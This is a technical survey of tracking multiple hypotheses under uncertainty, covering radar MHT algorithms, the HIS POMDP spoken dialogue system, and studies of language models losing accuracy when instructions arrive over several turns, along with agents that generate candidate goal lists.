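Different hypotheses often contain the same tracks in different combinations. In Hendeby and Karlsson's example, tracks 1 and 3 and their three reports give 30 hypotheses but only nine different tracks. Each existing track has three possible continuations (either of the two reports in its gate, or no report), and each of the three reports could start a new track.

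*Track-oriented* MHT stores these candidate tracks in trees, one for each object, where each branch is a possible history of that object. The tracker updates and scores each branch separately, and records which branches are incompatible because they use the same report. When it needs a complete explanation of the scene, it searches for the compatible set of tracks with the highest total score.

Working with candidate tracks instead of hypotheses saves more over time. With two tracks and two reports per scan, there are 6,520 hypotheses after three scans but only 80 candidate tracks.

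However, the tracker still has to find the best combination, which is much harder over several scans than within one. For three or more scans the problem is NP-hard, meaning no known method solves every large case quickly, so trackers generally use approximations. *m-best S-D assignment algorithm with application to multitarget tracking* (Popp, Pattipati and Bar-Shalom, 2001) describes one that finds roughly the best m combinations over a sliding window of scans. Its running time grows in proportion to m and to the number of scans in the window. It also grows with the cube of the number of reports per scan, so doubling the reports makes it take about eight times as long.

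A track-oriented tracker also has to estimate the probabilities of the competing explanations. A track's probability is the sum of the probabilities of all the complete hypotheses that contain it, but the tracker is designed to avoid listing those hypotheses. In practice, it adds up the probabilities of only the few best ones it can find.

Track trees also need pruning. The tracker deletes low-scoring branches and usually applies N-scan pruning, so the risks described above remain. Engineers long considered the track-oriented design more efficient, but Hendeby and Karlsson say that a tracker that stores hypotheses can now be quite efficient too.

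### Running times

Motro and Ghosh (2019), in *Scaling Data Association for Hypothesis-Oriented MHT*, measured how long it takes to generate the k best associations for random problems with 100 objects and 100 reports. Their version of Murty's algorithm found the ten best in 0.67 milliseconds and the 1,000 best in 29.7 milliseconds, so a hundred times as many hypotheses took 44 times as long.

Once the algorithm has k candidates, it can stop solving a subproblem as soon as the partial answer is worse than the worst candidate. This made the program about ten times faster. Gates, which limit the possible partners for each object, help with larger problems. Motro and Ghosh kept only 30 possible partners per object and still found the correct 200 best associations in every test.

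Hardware has mattered as much as algorithms. Motro and Ghosh ran code from a 1997 paper and found it about 40 times faster than the paper had reported.

They also tried random sampling, which some trackers use because it is simpler. Drawing ten thousand samples took 67.5 milliseconds and found associations with a combined probability 6.8 times that of the single best one. The first ten associations from Murty's algorithm reached 9.96 times that probability in a hundredth of the time. The sampler mostly drew improbable associations, some of them repeatedly.

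These timings start from a single parent. A real tracker starts each scan with many parents and has to solve at least one assignment problem for each. Motro and Ghosh conclude that a tracker with 200 parents can make more than ten updates a second for up to about 100 objects, or for more objects if the gates exclude more of the possible pairs.

### Lists full of near-copies

In the same random problems, the 1,000 best associations had a combined probability 982 times that of the best one, so on average each was 98% as probable as the best. A list of ten would have left out hundreds of explanations that were almost as probable.

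Random problems exaggerate this, since they contain no clearly right answer, but the same thing happens whenever a scene contains many separate uncertainties. In the example of the ten crossings, suppose a tracker without clusters keeps the ten best hypotheses. In the best one, all ten pairs swapped. Each of the other nine differs from it at only one crossing. Together the ten hold only 2.1% of the probability, and none of them has two pairs staying on their own sides. Such a list mostly repeats one explanation, so k has to be large before the list includes anything very different.

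Clustering is the obvious answer if the uncertainties are independent. If they aren't, the tracker might estimate the probability of each track without keeping a list of hypotheses. Chong, Mori and Reid cite 2014 work by Frank, Smyth and Ihler, who did this with a method related to belief propagation. Their estimates compared favourably with those from summing over the k best hypotheses.

### When the displayed answer keeps changing

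An operator usually sees only the most probable hypothesis. If two hypotheses have similar probabilities, a little new evidence can reverse their order. The labels on the screen then switch between aircraft, or a track jumps to a different position. In the crossing example, the display shows B as the northern aircraft until the identifying report arrives, and then shows A there.

Chong, Mori and Reid call this "hypothesis hopping" and say that operators find it very disconcerting. The change may be correct, since the tracker is meant to revise its answer. But an operator who has already acted on the first label can't always undo the action.

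One solution is to run the display a fixed time behind the radar, so that each moment shown also reflects the reports that came after it. Engineers call this *retrodiction* or smoothing. Suppose the identifying report comes 30 seconds after the aircraft cross, and the display is delayed by 40 seconds. By the time the display shows the crossing, "not swapped" is already much more probable, so the operator never sees the wrong labels.

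The drawback is that the positions are old. An aircraft at 250 metres per second travels 10 km in 40 seconds. That might be acceptable for someone studying traffic patterns but not for someone who has to prevent a collision. McMillan and Lim raise the same problem in general terms, noting that MHT goes through periods of uncertainty and that a user who can't wait for them to end needs some special measure.

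Some methods steady the display without a delay. Orguner mentions showing each cluster of tracks as an average position, along with its uncertainty and the expected number of objects in the cluster. This is smoother, but as with JPDA, the average can fall where there is no aircraft. Another method keeps a separate list of tracks for display and updates it from several hypotheses. A 2011 paper by Crouse, Willett and Bar-Shalom on a display "that operators do not hate" also combines hypotheses to produce a smoother picture in real time.

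All of these concern what the operator sees. The tracker can show one answer while keeping the others in memory, so it doesn't have to delay its output until more evidence arrives.

### When it pays to wait

Chong, Mori and Reid say that MHT is most useful when later scans can significantly change the likelihoods of the tracks and so reduce the ambiguity. They add, from experience with real data, that MHT is unnecessary when association is too easy and doesn't help when it is too difficult.

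In the crossing example, an identifying sensor that is right 90% of the time raises the tracker's chance of choosing correctly from 55% to 90%. If the sensor is right only 52% of the time, the probability of "swapped" falls from 0.55 to 0.53 when the sensor identifies A as the northern aircraft, and rises to 0.57 when it identifies B. The tracker chooses "swapped" in both cases, so it is right 55% of the time, the same as if it had not waited. A single reading improves the choice only if the sensor is right more than 55% of the time. Several weaker readings can together improve the choice, but only if they arrive before the tracker deletes the alternative.

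Keeping both hypotheses open also helps little in the easy case, because one is already almost certain. If "swapped" starts at 0.999, even a contrary reading from the 90% sensor leaves "not swapped" below 1%, so the tracker could have decided at once and lost almost nothing. This is consistent with Orguner's lecture, which recommends global nearest neighbour for strong signals and MHT mainly for weaker ones, if there is enough computing power.

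Motro and Ghosh tested a case where later evidence was decisive. They simulated 100 stationary points in three dimensions and three sensors, the first measuring x and y, the second x and z, and the third y and z. Suppose two points have nearly the same x. The first sensor finds their y values, 0.2 and 0.8, and the second finds their z values, 0.7 and 0.3, but nothing so far shows which y goes with which z. A tracker that has to pair them at this stage must guess, but one that keeps both possible pairings can identify the correct one when the third sensor detects a point at y = 0.2 and z = 0.7.

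With 1,000 hypotheses, the tracker made about half as many errors as with one, and could still process more than 30 updates a second. Each tenfold increase in the number of hypotheses reduced errors by about the same amount. However, the conditions were favourable. The sensors detected 99.5% of the points, false reports were rare, and the decisive evidence always came in the next scan.

In some tracking problems, waiting for more data helps much less. In video, a program often builds short, reliable pieces of track and then joins them together. How well two pieces fit may depend only on where one ends and the next begins, so earlier pieces add nothing to the comparison and later ones can do little to change it. Chong, Mori and Reid note that fast graph algorithms can find the best set of tracks in this situation, and that engineers have run them on graphs with several hundred thousand pieces.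 This approach fails when identifying a target requires comparing pieces that aren't adjacent. For example, a car's colour may be visible before it enters a tunnel and again several streets later, but in none of the pieces between.

Chong, Mori and Reid consider MHT indispensable for problems of that kind, in which position reports are frequent and identifying reports are rare. These problems also require the most computation, because every position report adds hypotheses while the tracker waits for an identification. They say that keeping hypotheses efficiently over long periods is an open area of research, and that engineers still need a way to predict when MHT will be useful.

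## A spoken dialogue system that tracked many possible user goals

Telephone dialogue systems of the 2000s had a problem much like a radar tracker's, because their input was unreliable and one wrong reading could spoil everything after it. Steve Young's group at Cambridge University built the Hidden Information State (HIS) system, which kept probabilities for many possible user goals throughout a conversation. The main paper on it is Young, Gasic and Keizer (2010). Neural networks and then language models replaced designs of this kind, but HIS remains a useful early example of a working system that maintained a belief about what a speaker wants. Its designers tested it on people against systems that kept one hypothesis.

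### Unreliable speech recognition

A speech recogniser turns audio into a ranked list of sentences the speaker may have said, each with a confidence score. *A case study of applying decision theory in the real world* (Williams, 2010) gives an example in which "Book a flight to Austin" ranks first with a score of 0.80 and "Need a flight to Boston" second with 0.05. The system then converts each sentence into a *dialogue act*, a short code for what the speaker meant. Conventional systems used only the top entry.

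In commercial systems at AT&T, the speech recogniser's top result was right 92.1% of the time for yes/no questions, but 77.6% of the time when callers named a city and state. Many errors came from speech the recogniser could not represent, such as an aside to a colleague. Confidence scores helped only partly, because any threshold accepted some errors and rejected some correct results.

Williams reproduces a call in which someone gave their name and the recogniser returned "Athens in Akron". The system asked whether the caller meant Athens in Georgia or in Greece. It failed to understand "neither" and repeated the question. The caller gave in and said Georgia, then asked to start over.

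The Cambridge group modeled conversation as a *partially observable Markov decision process*, or POMDP. In a POMDP, the situation changes step by step, the decision-maker can't observe it directly, and each action brings a reward or a penalty. In a dialogue, the hidden situation consists of the user's goal, what the user just said and the history of the conversation. The system keeps a probability distribution over these, called a belief, and picks the action with the highest expected total reward over the rest of the call. A plain Markov decision process, or MDP, treats the situation as known, so it keeps only one hypothesis.

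Williams describes a small simulated test with three cities and six possible trips. The system earned 10 points for the right ticket and lost 10 for the wrong one and 1 for each question. The POMDP beat the MDP by a margin that grew with the recognition error rate. The simulated recogniser returned a single sentence, with no score or ranked alternatives, so the advantage came from combining evidence across turns.

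Even this toy problem had 1,944 possible states. *POMDP-based Statistical Spoken Dialogue Systems* (Young, Gašić and colleagues, 2013) puts the number for a moderately sized real system at more than ten billion, far too many to update one by one.

### Splitting goals only when necessary

HIS gave tourist information about a town, so a user's goal might be "a moderately priced restaurant near the theatre". At the start of a call, the system put every possible goal into one group, called a *partition*, with a probability of 1. It needed only one probability for all the goals in a partition as long as nothing in the conversation distinguished them.

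*The Hidden Information State Approach to Dialog Management*, by Young, Schatzmann and colleagues, gives an example in which the recogniser reports a request for a bar. The system splits the "venue" partition into "bar", with a probability of 0.4, and "any other venue", with 0.6. These shares come from an *ontology*, a hand-written tree that lists the kinds of venue, the attributes of each kind and the values each attribute can take. The split divides the existing probability without adding evidence, so that the next step can raise one part and lower the other. If nobody mentions music, the system never separates bars with music from bars without it.

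Every entry on the recogniser's list could cause a split, so misheard words created partitions too. The ontology linked attributes. For instance, only restaurants had a type of food, so a request for Italian food counted as evidence that the user wanted a restaurant.

An agent told to "clean up the customer table" could group interpretations in the same way. It could treat "delete inactive customers" as one group and split it by cut-off date only when the employee said something relevant to the date.

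### Evidence from the whole list

After splitting, HIS updated its belief. Leaving out the dialogue history, the rule for a partition g and a dialogue act u is

new weight(g, u) ∝ c(u) × P(u | g, a) × old weight(g)

Here c(u) is the recogniser's confidence in the act, and a is the system's last prompt. The middle term is the probability that a user with that goal would give that reply to that prompt, so it lowers the weight of acts that make little sense in context. In *Still Talking to Machines (Cognitively Speaking)*, Young calls this filter extremely effective at reducing errors, especially in noise. The system sums the weights over all the acts to get the probability of each partition. The sum includes a *null* act for anything the user might have said that is not on the list.

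Suppose a hotel, a restaurant, a bar and a museum are equally probable goals, and the user asks for a restaurant twice. The first list has "hotel" with probability 0.5 and "restaurant" with 0.4. The second has "bar" with 0.5 and "restaurant" with 0.4. In both lists, the remaining 0.1 goes to the null act, which fits every goal equally well.

| Goal | Factor from first list | Factor from second list | Product | New probability |
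|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurant | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 65.8% |
| Hotel | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.06 | 15.8% |
| Bar | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.06 | 15.8% |
| Museum | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 2.6% |

"Restaurant" is now well ahead, although the recogniser never ranked it first. A system that used only the recogniser's top result each time would have switched its guess from "hotel" to "bar".

The method depends on the recogniser making different mistakes each time. If both lists had ranked "hotel" first with the same scores, the product would have been 0.36 for the hotel and 0.25 for the restaurant, and repetition would have strengthened the error.

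Young, Schatzmann and colleagues give a sample conversation in which a user asks for a restaurant and the system twice asks about a hotel. By then the restaurant and hotel goals have similar probabilities, so the system asks the user to choose. Meanwhile it has begun to collect evidence for Russian food, and it eventually recommends an expensive Russian restaurant. It recovers without a special routine for errors, but it asks the user five questions before making the recommendation.

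### Choosing an action from a summary

The full belief was too large for the system to learn a separate response to every version of it. HIS therefore reduced it to a summary of a few features, including the probabilities of the two leading hypotheses and the type of the user's last act. It then found the nearest of 750 to 1,000 typical summaries it had stored and took the action that had earned the most reward for that summary in training. The actions were general, such as asking for more information, confirming, offering a venue or asking the user to pick between two options. Hand-written rules then filled in the details, usually from the leading hypothesis.

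For example, the system might ask the user to choose between the top two hypotheses if their probabilities were 0.48 and 0.45, but make an offer if they were 0.95 and 0.02. The lower-ranked hypotheses had little direct influence on the next action. The system kept them because, if the user rejected the offer, the leading hypothesis would lose probability and another would take its place.

The system needed about 100,000 conversations to learn which action suited which summary, so the group used a simulated user. The system earned 20 points for a successful conversation and lost 1 point per turn.

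### Keeping the number of partitions down

The number of partitions grew exponentially as a conversation went on. In *Effective Handling of Dialogue State in the Hidden Information State POMDP-based Dialogue*, Gašić and Young ran 3,000 simulated conversations with ten-entry lists and a 40% error rate. The average belief update took 0.031 seconds at first and 1.138 seconds late in the longest conversations. A caller expects a reply within about a second, and that second also has to cover speech recognition and speech output.

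Gašić and Young removed distinctions between partitions rather than deleting improbable partitions, which would have lost goals permanently, as it does in trackers. Their system added up the probability of each attribute value over all partitions and found the lowest, say Italian food. It then merged each partition in which the food was Italian with the otherwise identical one in which it was not, so every goal still belonged to some partition. If the user mentioned Italian food again, the system could split the partitions again, although it had lost the earlier evidence on that point.

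Adding up the probabilities first also avoided a fault in an earlier method, which merged individual partitions with the ones they had split from. That method could discard a probable value if its probability was spread across many small partitions. The same can happen with N-scan pruning.

Gašić and Young compared limits of 3, 30 and 300 partitions. With a limit of 3, the system did badly even without recognition errors, because users typically had about four requirements and three partitions could represent only about two. The difference between 30 and 300 was mostly not statistically significant, and raising the limit to 3,000 did not improve performance further.

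The result changed when the simulated user sometimes switched goals after an offer. At high error rates, a limit of 30 then worked better than 300. HIS assumed that a user's goal stayed the same, so it kept counting old evidence against the new goal, and heavier pruning happened to discard some of that evidence. Pruning is a crude way to handle changing goals, but this finding shows that a larger set of hypotheses is not always better.

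### Tests against single-hypothesis systems

In simulations that Young reports, HIS was substantially more robust than an MDP system at high error rates. Gašić, Keizer and colleagues (2008), in *Training and Evaluation of the HIS POMDP Dialogue System in Noise*, found that training on the recogniser's top two entries gave better success rates in heavy noise than training on the top one. They wanted to try longer lists but lacked the computing power.

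They then recruited 36 people to find hotels, bars and restaurants in a fictitious town, at three levels of background noise. The recogniser got 32.9% of words wrong, and 25.2% of the items of meaning that reached the dialogue manager were wrong. The trial compared HIS with an MDP system, each with both a hand-written and a trained policy for choosing actions. It produced 432 conversations, 108 for each of the four versions. A conversation succeeded if the user found a suitable venue and all the details requested, or learned that no such venue existed.

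| System | Successful conversations | Success rate | Average turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hypothesis, hand-written policy | 70 of 108 | 64.8% | 5.9 |
| One hypothesis, trained policy | 71 of 108 | 65.7% | 6.2 |
| HIS, hand-written policy | 69 of 108 | 63.9% | 8.6 |
| HIS, trained policy | 85 of 108 | 78.7% | 6.4 |

The trained HIS system succeeded in 14 more conversations than the trained single-hypothesis system, a gap of about twice its standard error. But with a hand-written policy, HIS did no better than the other systems and took longer. Keeping many hypotheses helped only when the system also had a good way to decide when to confirm, ask or act.

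The participants found trained HIS no more natural to talk to than the single-hypothesis systems, rating it 3.41 out of 5 against 3.42 and 3.52. The trial was too small to show how the advantage varied with noise. Gašić and colleagues estimated that this would take at least ten times as much data, and the trial had already taken them about 30 days of work.

The 2013 review by Young and colleagues describes a test of two POMDP systems and an older hand-coded one with real callers to a Pittsburgh bus information line. The hand-coded system did slightly better when speech recognition was accurate, and the POMDP systems did better when it was poor. Multiple hypothesis tracking likewise helps little in easy cases.

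### Why the approach receded

HIS could track only goals that its ontology described. This limit was reasonable for a database search, since moving to a new subject required only a new ontology and a new database. Gašić and Young's version covered more than 500 places in Cambridge, with up to ten attributes each. An instruction such as "clean up the customer table" has no such list of attributes, and nobody could write one for everything people ask of a general assistant.

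In his overview, Young also wrote that HIS had difficulty representing a change of goal, and that its mix of hand-written rules and statistics was hard to train from data. The Cambridge group built an alternative that kept separate probabilities for attributes such as food and area. It allowed for changing goals and performed about as well as HIS, but ignored many of the connections between attributes, such as the concentration of restaurants in the town centre.

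Researchers could use neural networks to learn the update itself. In *Deep Neural Network Approach for the Dialog State Tracking Challenge*, Henderson, Thomson and Young trained a network to track the state of a conversation for a competition between research groups. Later systems used language models to interpret what users say, and usually to choose the reply as well.

Typed instructions also lack the evidence that HIS used best. When Gašić and colleagues gave their language-understanding component exact transcripts of users' speech, its error rate fell from 25.2% to 4.1%, so most of the uncertainty in the trial was about which words the user had spoken. An agent that reads "clean up the customer table" knows the words but has to work out what they mean, and no recogniser gives it a scored list of possible meanings.

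Newer agents have kept much of the probabilistic reasoning in HIS but largely dropped the ontology, because they can write possible goals in free text. Lin and colleagues (2026) used essentially the HIS update without the recogniser's confidence scores. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues (2026) built an assistant that chooses questions and actions by their expected results, as in a POMDP. Free text lets agents consider goals that no designer listed, but they lose the guarantee in HIS that every goal within the ontology belonged to some partition.

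## Language models that answer before the user has finished explaining

An ordinary chat assistant keeps no list of possible goals. It writes each reply from the conversation so far, including its own earlier replies. If a reply is based on a guess, the guess stays in the conversation next to what the user said. Laban and Hayashi tested how well models handle this by splitting complete instructions into pieces and giving the models one piece at a time.

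### Splitting an instruction

One of their instructions is an arithmetic problem about a boy called Jay, who is making snowballs. The split version has five pieces, which in short form are:

1. How long until Jay is ready for the snowball fight?
2. The fight is against his sister.
3. He makes 20 snowballs an hour.
4. He needs 60.
5. Two melt every 15 minutes.

A model that answers after the fourth piece will give three hours, which is correct based on the information so far. The fifth piece means that Jay loses eight snowballs an hour, leaving a net gain of 12, so he needs five hours. The model then has to abandon its first answer.

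Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, simulated the user. It had all the pieces, and on each turn it chose one that suited the conversation and reworded it. The model under test was not told that more information was coming. GPT-4o-mini also sorted each reply into one of seven kinds, such as a clarifying question, a refusal or an answer attempt, and software graded the answer attempts. A run ended when the model gave a correct answer or the pieces ran out, so a model could make several attempts.

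The experiment tested 15 models on 600 instructions from six tasks, with ten runs of each instruction in each setting. That came to more than 200,000 simulated conversations. Laban and Hayashi checked a sample of the conversations by hand and judged about 98% of the sample valid.

In one comparison setting, the model received the original instruction whole. In the other, it received all the pieces as a list in a single message, to test whether the rewording had lost information.

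### How far the scores fell

The paper's introduction describes a fall from about 90% to 65%. Its detailed results show a larger one. These are the averages over all the models tested on each task:

| Task | Whole instruction | All pieces at once | One piece per turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python functions | 72 | 66 | 51 |
| Database queries | 88 | 81 | 36 |
| Calls to software tools | 90 | 89 | 51 |
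| Maths problems | 87 | 86 | 60 |
| Captions for tables | 36 | 36 | 24 |
| Summaries of documents | 22 | 21 | 14 |

The average score fell from 84% to 49% on the first four tasks, which have right and wrong answers. The other two tasks use quality scores out of 100. Across all six, models lost an average of 39% of their original score when they received the pieces one at a time, but only about 5% when they received them all together, so rewording explains little of the loss. The two reasoning models in the test, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, lost about as much as the others.

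Laban and Hayashi divided 31 instructions into two to eight pieces and tested them on GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, because five or more tiny messages may seem an unfair way to give an instruction. Both models did worse even with only two pieces.

Translation showed no such loss. GPT-4o scored 40.9 when it received a German document two sentences at a time, compared with 35.9 when it received the whole document at once. Each new sentence adds to the translation without changing the earlier part, whereas in the snowball example, learning that the snowballs melt changes the whole answer. Long conversations seem to hurt performance mainly when a later message can overturn earlier work.

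#### Aptitude and reliability

Laban and Hayashi divided the loss into two parts. *Aptitude* is the 90th percentile of a model's scores over ten runs of an instruction, and *unreliability* is the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles. Splitting the instructions lowered aptitude by 16% on average but raised unreliability by 112%, leaving a gap of about 50 points between good and bad runs of the same instruction.

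The models could often still solve the problem, but much less consistently. But the measure exaggerates the contrast. If a model solves a maths problem in all ten runs when it gets the whole instruction at once, and in six out of ten when it gets the instruction in pieces, its aptitude stays at 100 while its unreliability rises from 0 to 100.

Making the models less random did not make them reliable when instructions were split. At the lowest randomness setting, GPT-4o's unreliability was 2.8 points with whole instructions but about 30 with split ones. A small difference in an early reply can alter every later one, much as a wrong association moves a tracker's next gate.

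### Early answers and low scores

Laban and Hayashi also grouped the runs by how far into the conversation the model first attempted an answer:

| First answer attempt | Average score |
|---|---|
| First fifth of the conversation | 30.9 |
| Second fifth | 40.5 |
| Third fifth | 51.7 |
| Fourth fifth | 60.4 |
| Last fifth | 64.4 |

The table covers only Python and maths, because in the other four tasks models usually attempted an answer on the first turn. All 15 models scored higher when their first answer came in the last fifth of the conversation than when it came in the first fifth. Laban and Hayashi suggest that a model that answers early fills the gaps with assumptions and then fails to drop them. The length of the answers gives this some support, since even the correct Python programs were 27% longer after a split conversation, as if the models had been adding to old attempts instead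 of starting again.

This doesn't prove that waiting would have raised the scores, because hard problems could cause both early answers and low scores. A model that understands a problem poorly may not notice what information is missing. Some evidence suggests that difficulty matters more in long conversations. In *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, Tack, Laban and Neville (2026) made database questions harder by withholding a hint. GPT-5.5's accuracy fell by 3.6% when each question came in one message, and by 9.0% when the user developed and changed the request over several turns.

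The table may also be distorted because a run ends once the model answers correctly. Suppose a model first answers on the third of six possible turns. If the answer is wrong and the conversation continues to the sixth turn, the attempt counts as halfway through. But a correct answer ends the run, which makes the third turn the last. Unless the grouping allowed for this, every correct first answer would be counted in the last fifth of its conversation.

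A fairer test would compare early and late answers by one model to one instruction. Laban and Hayashi made that kind of comparison for reply length. Runs with the shortest replies averaged 40.7, and runs with the longest averaged 35.6. That difference is far smaller than the one between 30.9 and 64.4 in the timing comparison. Differences between problems and between models may therefore account for much of the timing result, although length is not the same as timing.

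#### Making models wait

In *Found in Conversation*, Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) directly changed when five small models answered split maths problems. First they simply told the models to wait until the user had stated every necessary value. Scores rose for two models, including Phi-4 (from 61.2% to 67.9%), and fell for three, including Llama-3.1-8B (from 44.7% to 31.3%).

Training worked better. Chen and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on conversations in which the assistant deferred or asked for details until the user had given the last piece of the request. Its score rose to 55.6%, compared with 71.5% when it received all the pieces in one message, so the training recovered about 40% of the loss. Waiting may account for only part of that gain, because the training conversations also ended in worked answers.

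In a second stage of training, the model learned to give the same answer at the end of a split conversation as it would if it saw all the pieces in a list. This raised its score to 71.7%, closing the rest of the gap. After both stages, the five models reached between 92% and 100% of their original scores with all the pieces given at once.

Early answers therefore probably cause part of the loss, but a model that has waited may still use scattered information badly. Before training, some models also failed to attempt an answer in 5% to 22% of conversations, even after receiving the last piece of information.

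### Repeating what the user said

Laban and Hayashi tried two ways to help models without retraining them. In *recap*, the conversation runs as before, and then one extra message restates all the pieces and gives the model a last try. In *snowball*, every new message also restates all the earlier pieces.

| Model | Whole instruction | One piece per turn | Repeated reminders | Recap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
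| GPT-4o-mini | 86.8 | 50.4 | 61.8 | 66.5 |
| GPT-4o | 93.0 | 59.1 | 65.3 | 76.6 |

The recap recovered about half the loss, but in a real conversation there is no way to know which message will be the user's last. Reminders avoid that problem, though they recovered only 31% of the loss for GPT-4o-mini and 18% for GPT-4o.

Both methods leave the model's old answers in the conversation. To find out how much harm those answers do, Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, took finished conversations, replaced every assistant reply before the last with the word "Acknowledged", and had the model write its final reply again. Across five models and the same six tasks, this raised scores by an average of 2.7 points, after splitting the instructions had lowered them by 18.6.

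Results differed widely between tasks. Scores for tool calls rose by 22.3 points, but scores for Python fell by 13.3, perhaps because the models lost useful work along with the mistakes. On tasks with right and wrong answers, the change corrected 303 of 595 failures but turned 195 of 1,329 successes into failures. Some of these reversals may be due to chance, since the models did not always give the same results even at the lowest randomness setting. An assistant that clears old answers would need a way to tell which ones to keep.

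### The case for guessing early

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, argue that an early guess is not simply an error. Developers train assistants to be helpful, and users usually prefer a provisional answer to a series of questions, so training rewards a model for guessing what a typical user would want.

They also argue that the simulated users make recovery harder. When the model answers "three hours", a real person might say that the answer is wrong, but the simulated user just mentions the melting. The model may treat the lack of objection as acceptance of its answer and the new fact as a minor addition.

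Their remedy is a second model, the *mediator*, which reads the whole conversation and rewrites it as one complete request from the user. The assistant answers that request instead of the original messages. The mediator follows a short list of rules. Another model derived these rules by comparing failed conversations with the corresponding full instructions, using five examples from each task. One rule is to take facts only from the user and ignore the assistant's replies.

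Liu and colleagues tested this on the four tasks with right and wrong answers, after putting the pieces into a more natural order:

| Model | Whole instruction | One piece per turn | With the mediator |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 86.9 | 53.6 | 73.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 91.1 | 48.5 | 72.6 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 (reasoning) | 94.7 | 60.8 | 81.9 |

The paper reports an average of 92.7 for GPT-5.2 with whole instructions, but the model's four task scores average 91.1. Depending on which average is used, the mediator recovered between 57% and 62% of the loss. Forgetting does not seem to be the main problem, because a memory system that stored and retrieved the user's facts raised GPT-4o-mini's score only from 53.6 to 56.5.

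These results support the claim that models misread how the messages fit together. They are weaker evidence about users who object to wrong answers, since Liu and colleagues tested rewriting instead. The rules also came from conversations with the same simulated user that was later used to test the mediator, and real users vary more.

Liu and colleagues go too far when they argue that neither larger models nor better training can close the gap. They reason that the user's messages leave out information the model needs. That is true early in the conversation, but by the last turn the messages contain all of it, and the mediator extracts what it needs from the same text. Chen and colleagues closed most of the gap with training alone. Liu and colleagues also say that models of all sizes degrade by about 60%, but 60% is roughly the share of their score that the models kept.

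The mediator makes a fresh choice from all the evidence at each turn instead of keeping several interpretations open, so the assistant may recover from an earlier mistake. If the employee mentions the sales team's repeated calls, the mediator can rewrite "clean up the customer table" as a request to merge duplicates. But the assistant sees only the rewritten request, so it cannot detect when the mediator has chosen wrongly. Rewriting also cannot restore records that the agent has already deleted.

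### Newer models

Newer models still lose accuracy when instructions arrive in pieces, but the loss varies widely between tests. According to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, Laban's team repeated the experiment on models from GPT-5 onward and found an average loss of 33%, down from 39%. Some models lost only 10% to 20% on Python tasks.

Li and colleagues give the most useful figures for models released in 2026, because they ran old and new models on all six tasks under the same conditions. GPT-5.6 Luna lost 13.7 points and Grok 4.5 lost 16.4, compared with 19.3 for GPT-4o. The comparison holds only within their study. GPT-4o lost about 28 points in the original experiment, so changes in the set-up can affect the size of the loss as much as several generations of models.

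Tack and colleagues found smaller losses in most tasks when the user revealed further details over two later messages. GPT-5.5 fell from 99% to 96% on maths, from 80% to 76% on database queries and from 86% to 80% on repairing real software. On web research it fell from 65% to 46%. The 46% may be partly due to chance, because the test had only 100 questions and the model scored 57% in longer conversations where the user also corrected details and changed tasks.

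Their scripted user often introduced a new detail with a phrase such as "I forgot to mention", which signals that the model was missing information. This may explain some of the difference from the earlier experiments. When the user moved to a related task partway through, GPT-5.5's scores fell to 87.5% on maths and 65% on database queries. Restating the user's current goal and conditions at every turn raised the database score to 75%, still below the 80% the model reached with a single message.

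*ToolTurns* (2026) covers a different situation, in which the user makes follow-up requests. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 74.7% on opening requests and 68.6% on second follow-ups. Part of that drop may come from the grading, because the judge did not have the tool results from earlier requests.

Assistants now ask for clarification fairly often, at least in some settings. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) applies the split-instruction test to assistants that retrieve documents. The assistants attempted an answer in 44.2% of turns and asked for clarification in 40.7%. They rarely set out several possible answers for different cases, which is the closest equivalent to showing the user more than one interpretation. Such replies, together with refusals, empty replies and lists of questions, made up only 6.1% of turns.

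## Dialogue agents that write their own list of possible goals

Without an ontology like the one in the Hidden Information State system, an agent that tracks several possible goals has to invent them during the conversation. Two recent systems use a language model to do this. *Open-Universe Assistance Games* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, 2025) presents GOOD, which writes lists of goals in plain English and compares them in pairs. *BALAR* (Echarghaoui, Wu and Fox, 2026) presents a system that divides a request into separate points of uncertainty and keeps a probability for every combination of answers.

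### Lists that grow with the conversation

In an ordinary assistance game, the designer specifies which goals a user might have. Ma and colleagues let the user have several goals at once and let the set change over time. In their example, someone begins with "buy cake ingredients", narrows this to a vanilla cake for 12 people, and then adds that it must be dairy-free.

Each hypothesis in GOOD ("Goals from Open-ended Dialogue") is a list of up to eight goals. For the customer table, one list could contain both "put dates in one format" and "merge duplicates", so the agent doesn't have to treat these as rival interpretations.

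GOOD repeats four steps:

1. A language model reads the conversation and the current lists, and proposes new lists. It can't delete any at this step.
2. The agent removes lists that have become irrelevant, unsafe or repetitive, or that have lost too many comparisons.
3. If the user has just said something, the model compares pairs of lists and judges which better represents what the user wants.
4. The model chooses an action, such as adding an item to a shopping cart or asking another question. Only lists with high enough scores count as settled goals.

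To save time, GOOD compares 30% of the possible pairs in each round. A win gives a list two win points, and a defeat gives it two loss points. The model can also judge both lists equally likely, which gives each a win point, or equally unlikely, which gives each a loss point. The score is the average of a *Beta distribution*, a standard way to describe uncertainty about a success rate:

score = (win points + 1) / (win points + loss points + 2)

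A new list therefore starts at 0.5. GOOD acts on a list if its score is at least 0.85 and the variance of the distribution is at most 0.02. The variance limit is meant to exclude lists with too few comparisons, but it has no effect with these settings because every list that scores at least 0.85 has a variance below 0.017.

| Record | Score | High enough to act on? |
|---|---|---|
| Three wins | 0.875 | Yes |
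| Three wins, one defeat | 0.70 | No |
| Eight wins, one defeat | 0.85 | Yes |
| Five ties as "equally likely" | 0.857 | Yes |

### Why a win rate is not a probability

Pairwise wins show which list is more probable, but not by how much. Suppose four lists have probabilities of 28%, 26%, 24% and 22%. If the model always picks the more probable list of a pair, the 28% list wins all three of its comparisons and scores 0.875. GOOD would then act on it, even though it has a 72% chance of being wrong.

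Ties cause a similar problem. If six lists are equally plausible, a belief gives each a probability of one sixth. But if the model compares every pair and rates each pair as a tie between likely lists, all six lists score 0.857 and pass the threshold. The scores don't have to add up to one, so support for one list need not reduce support for another.

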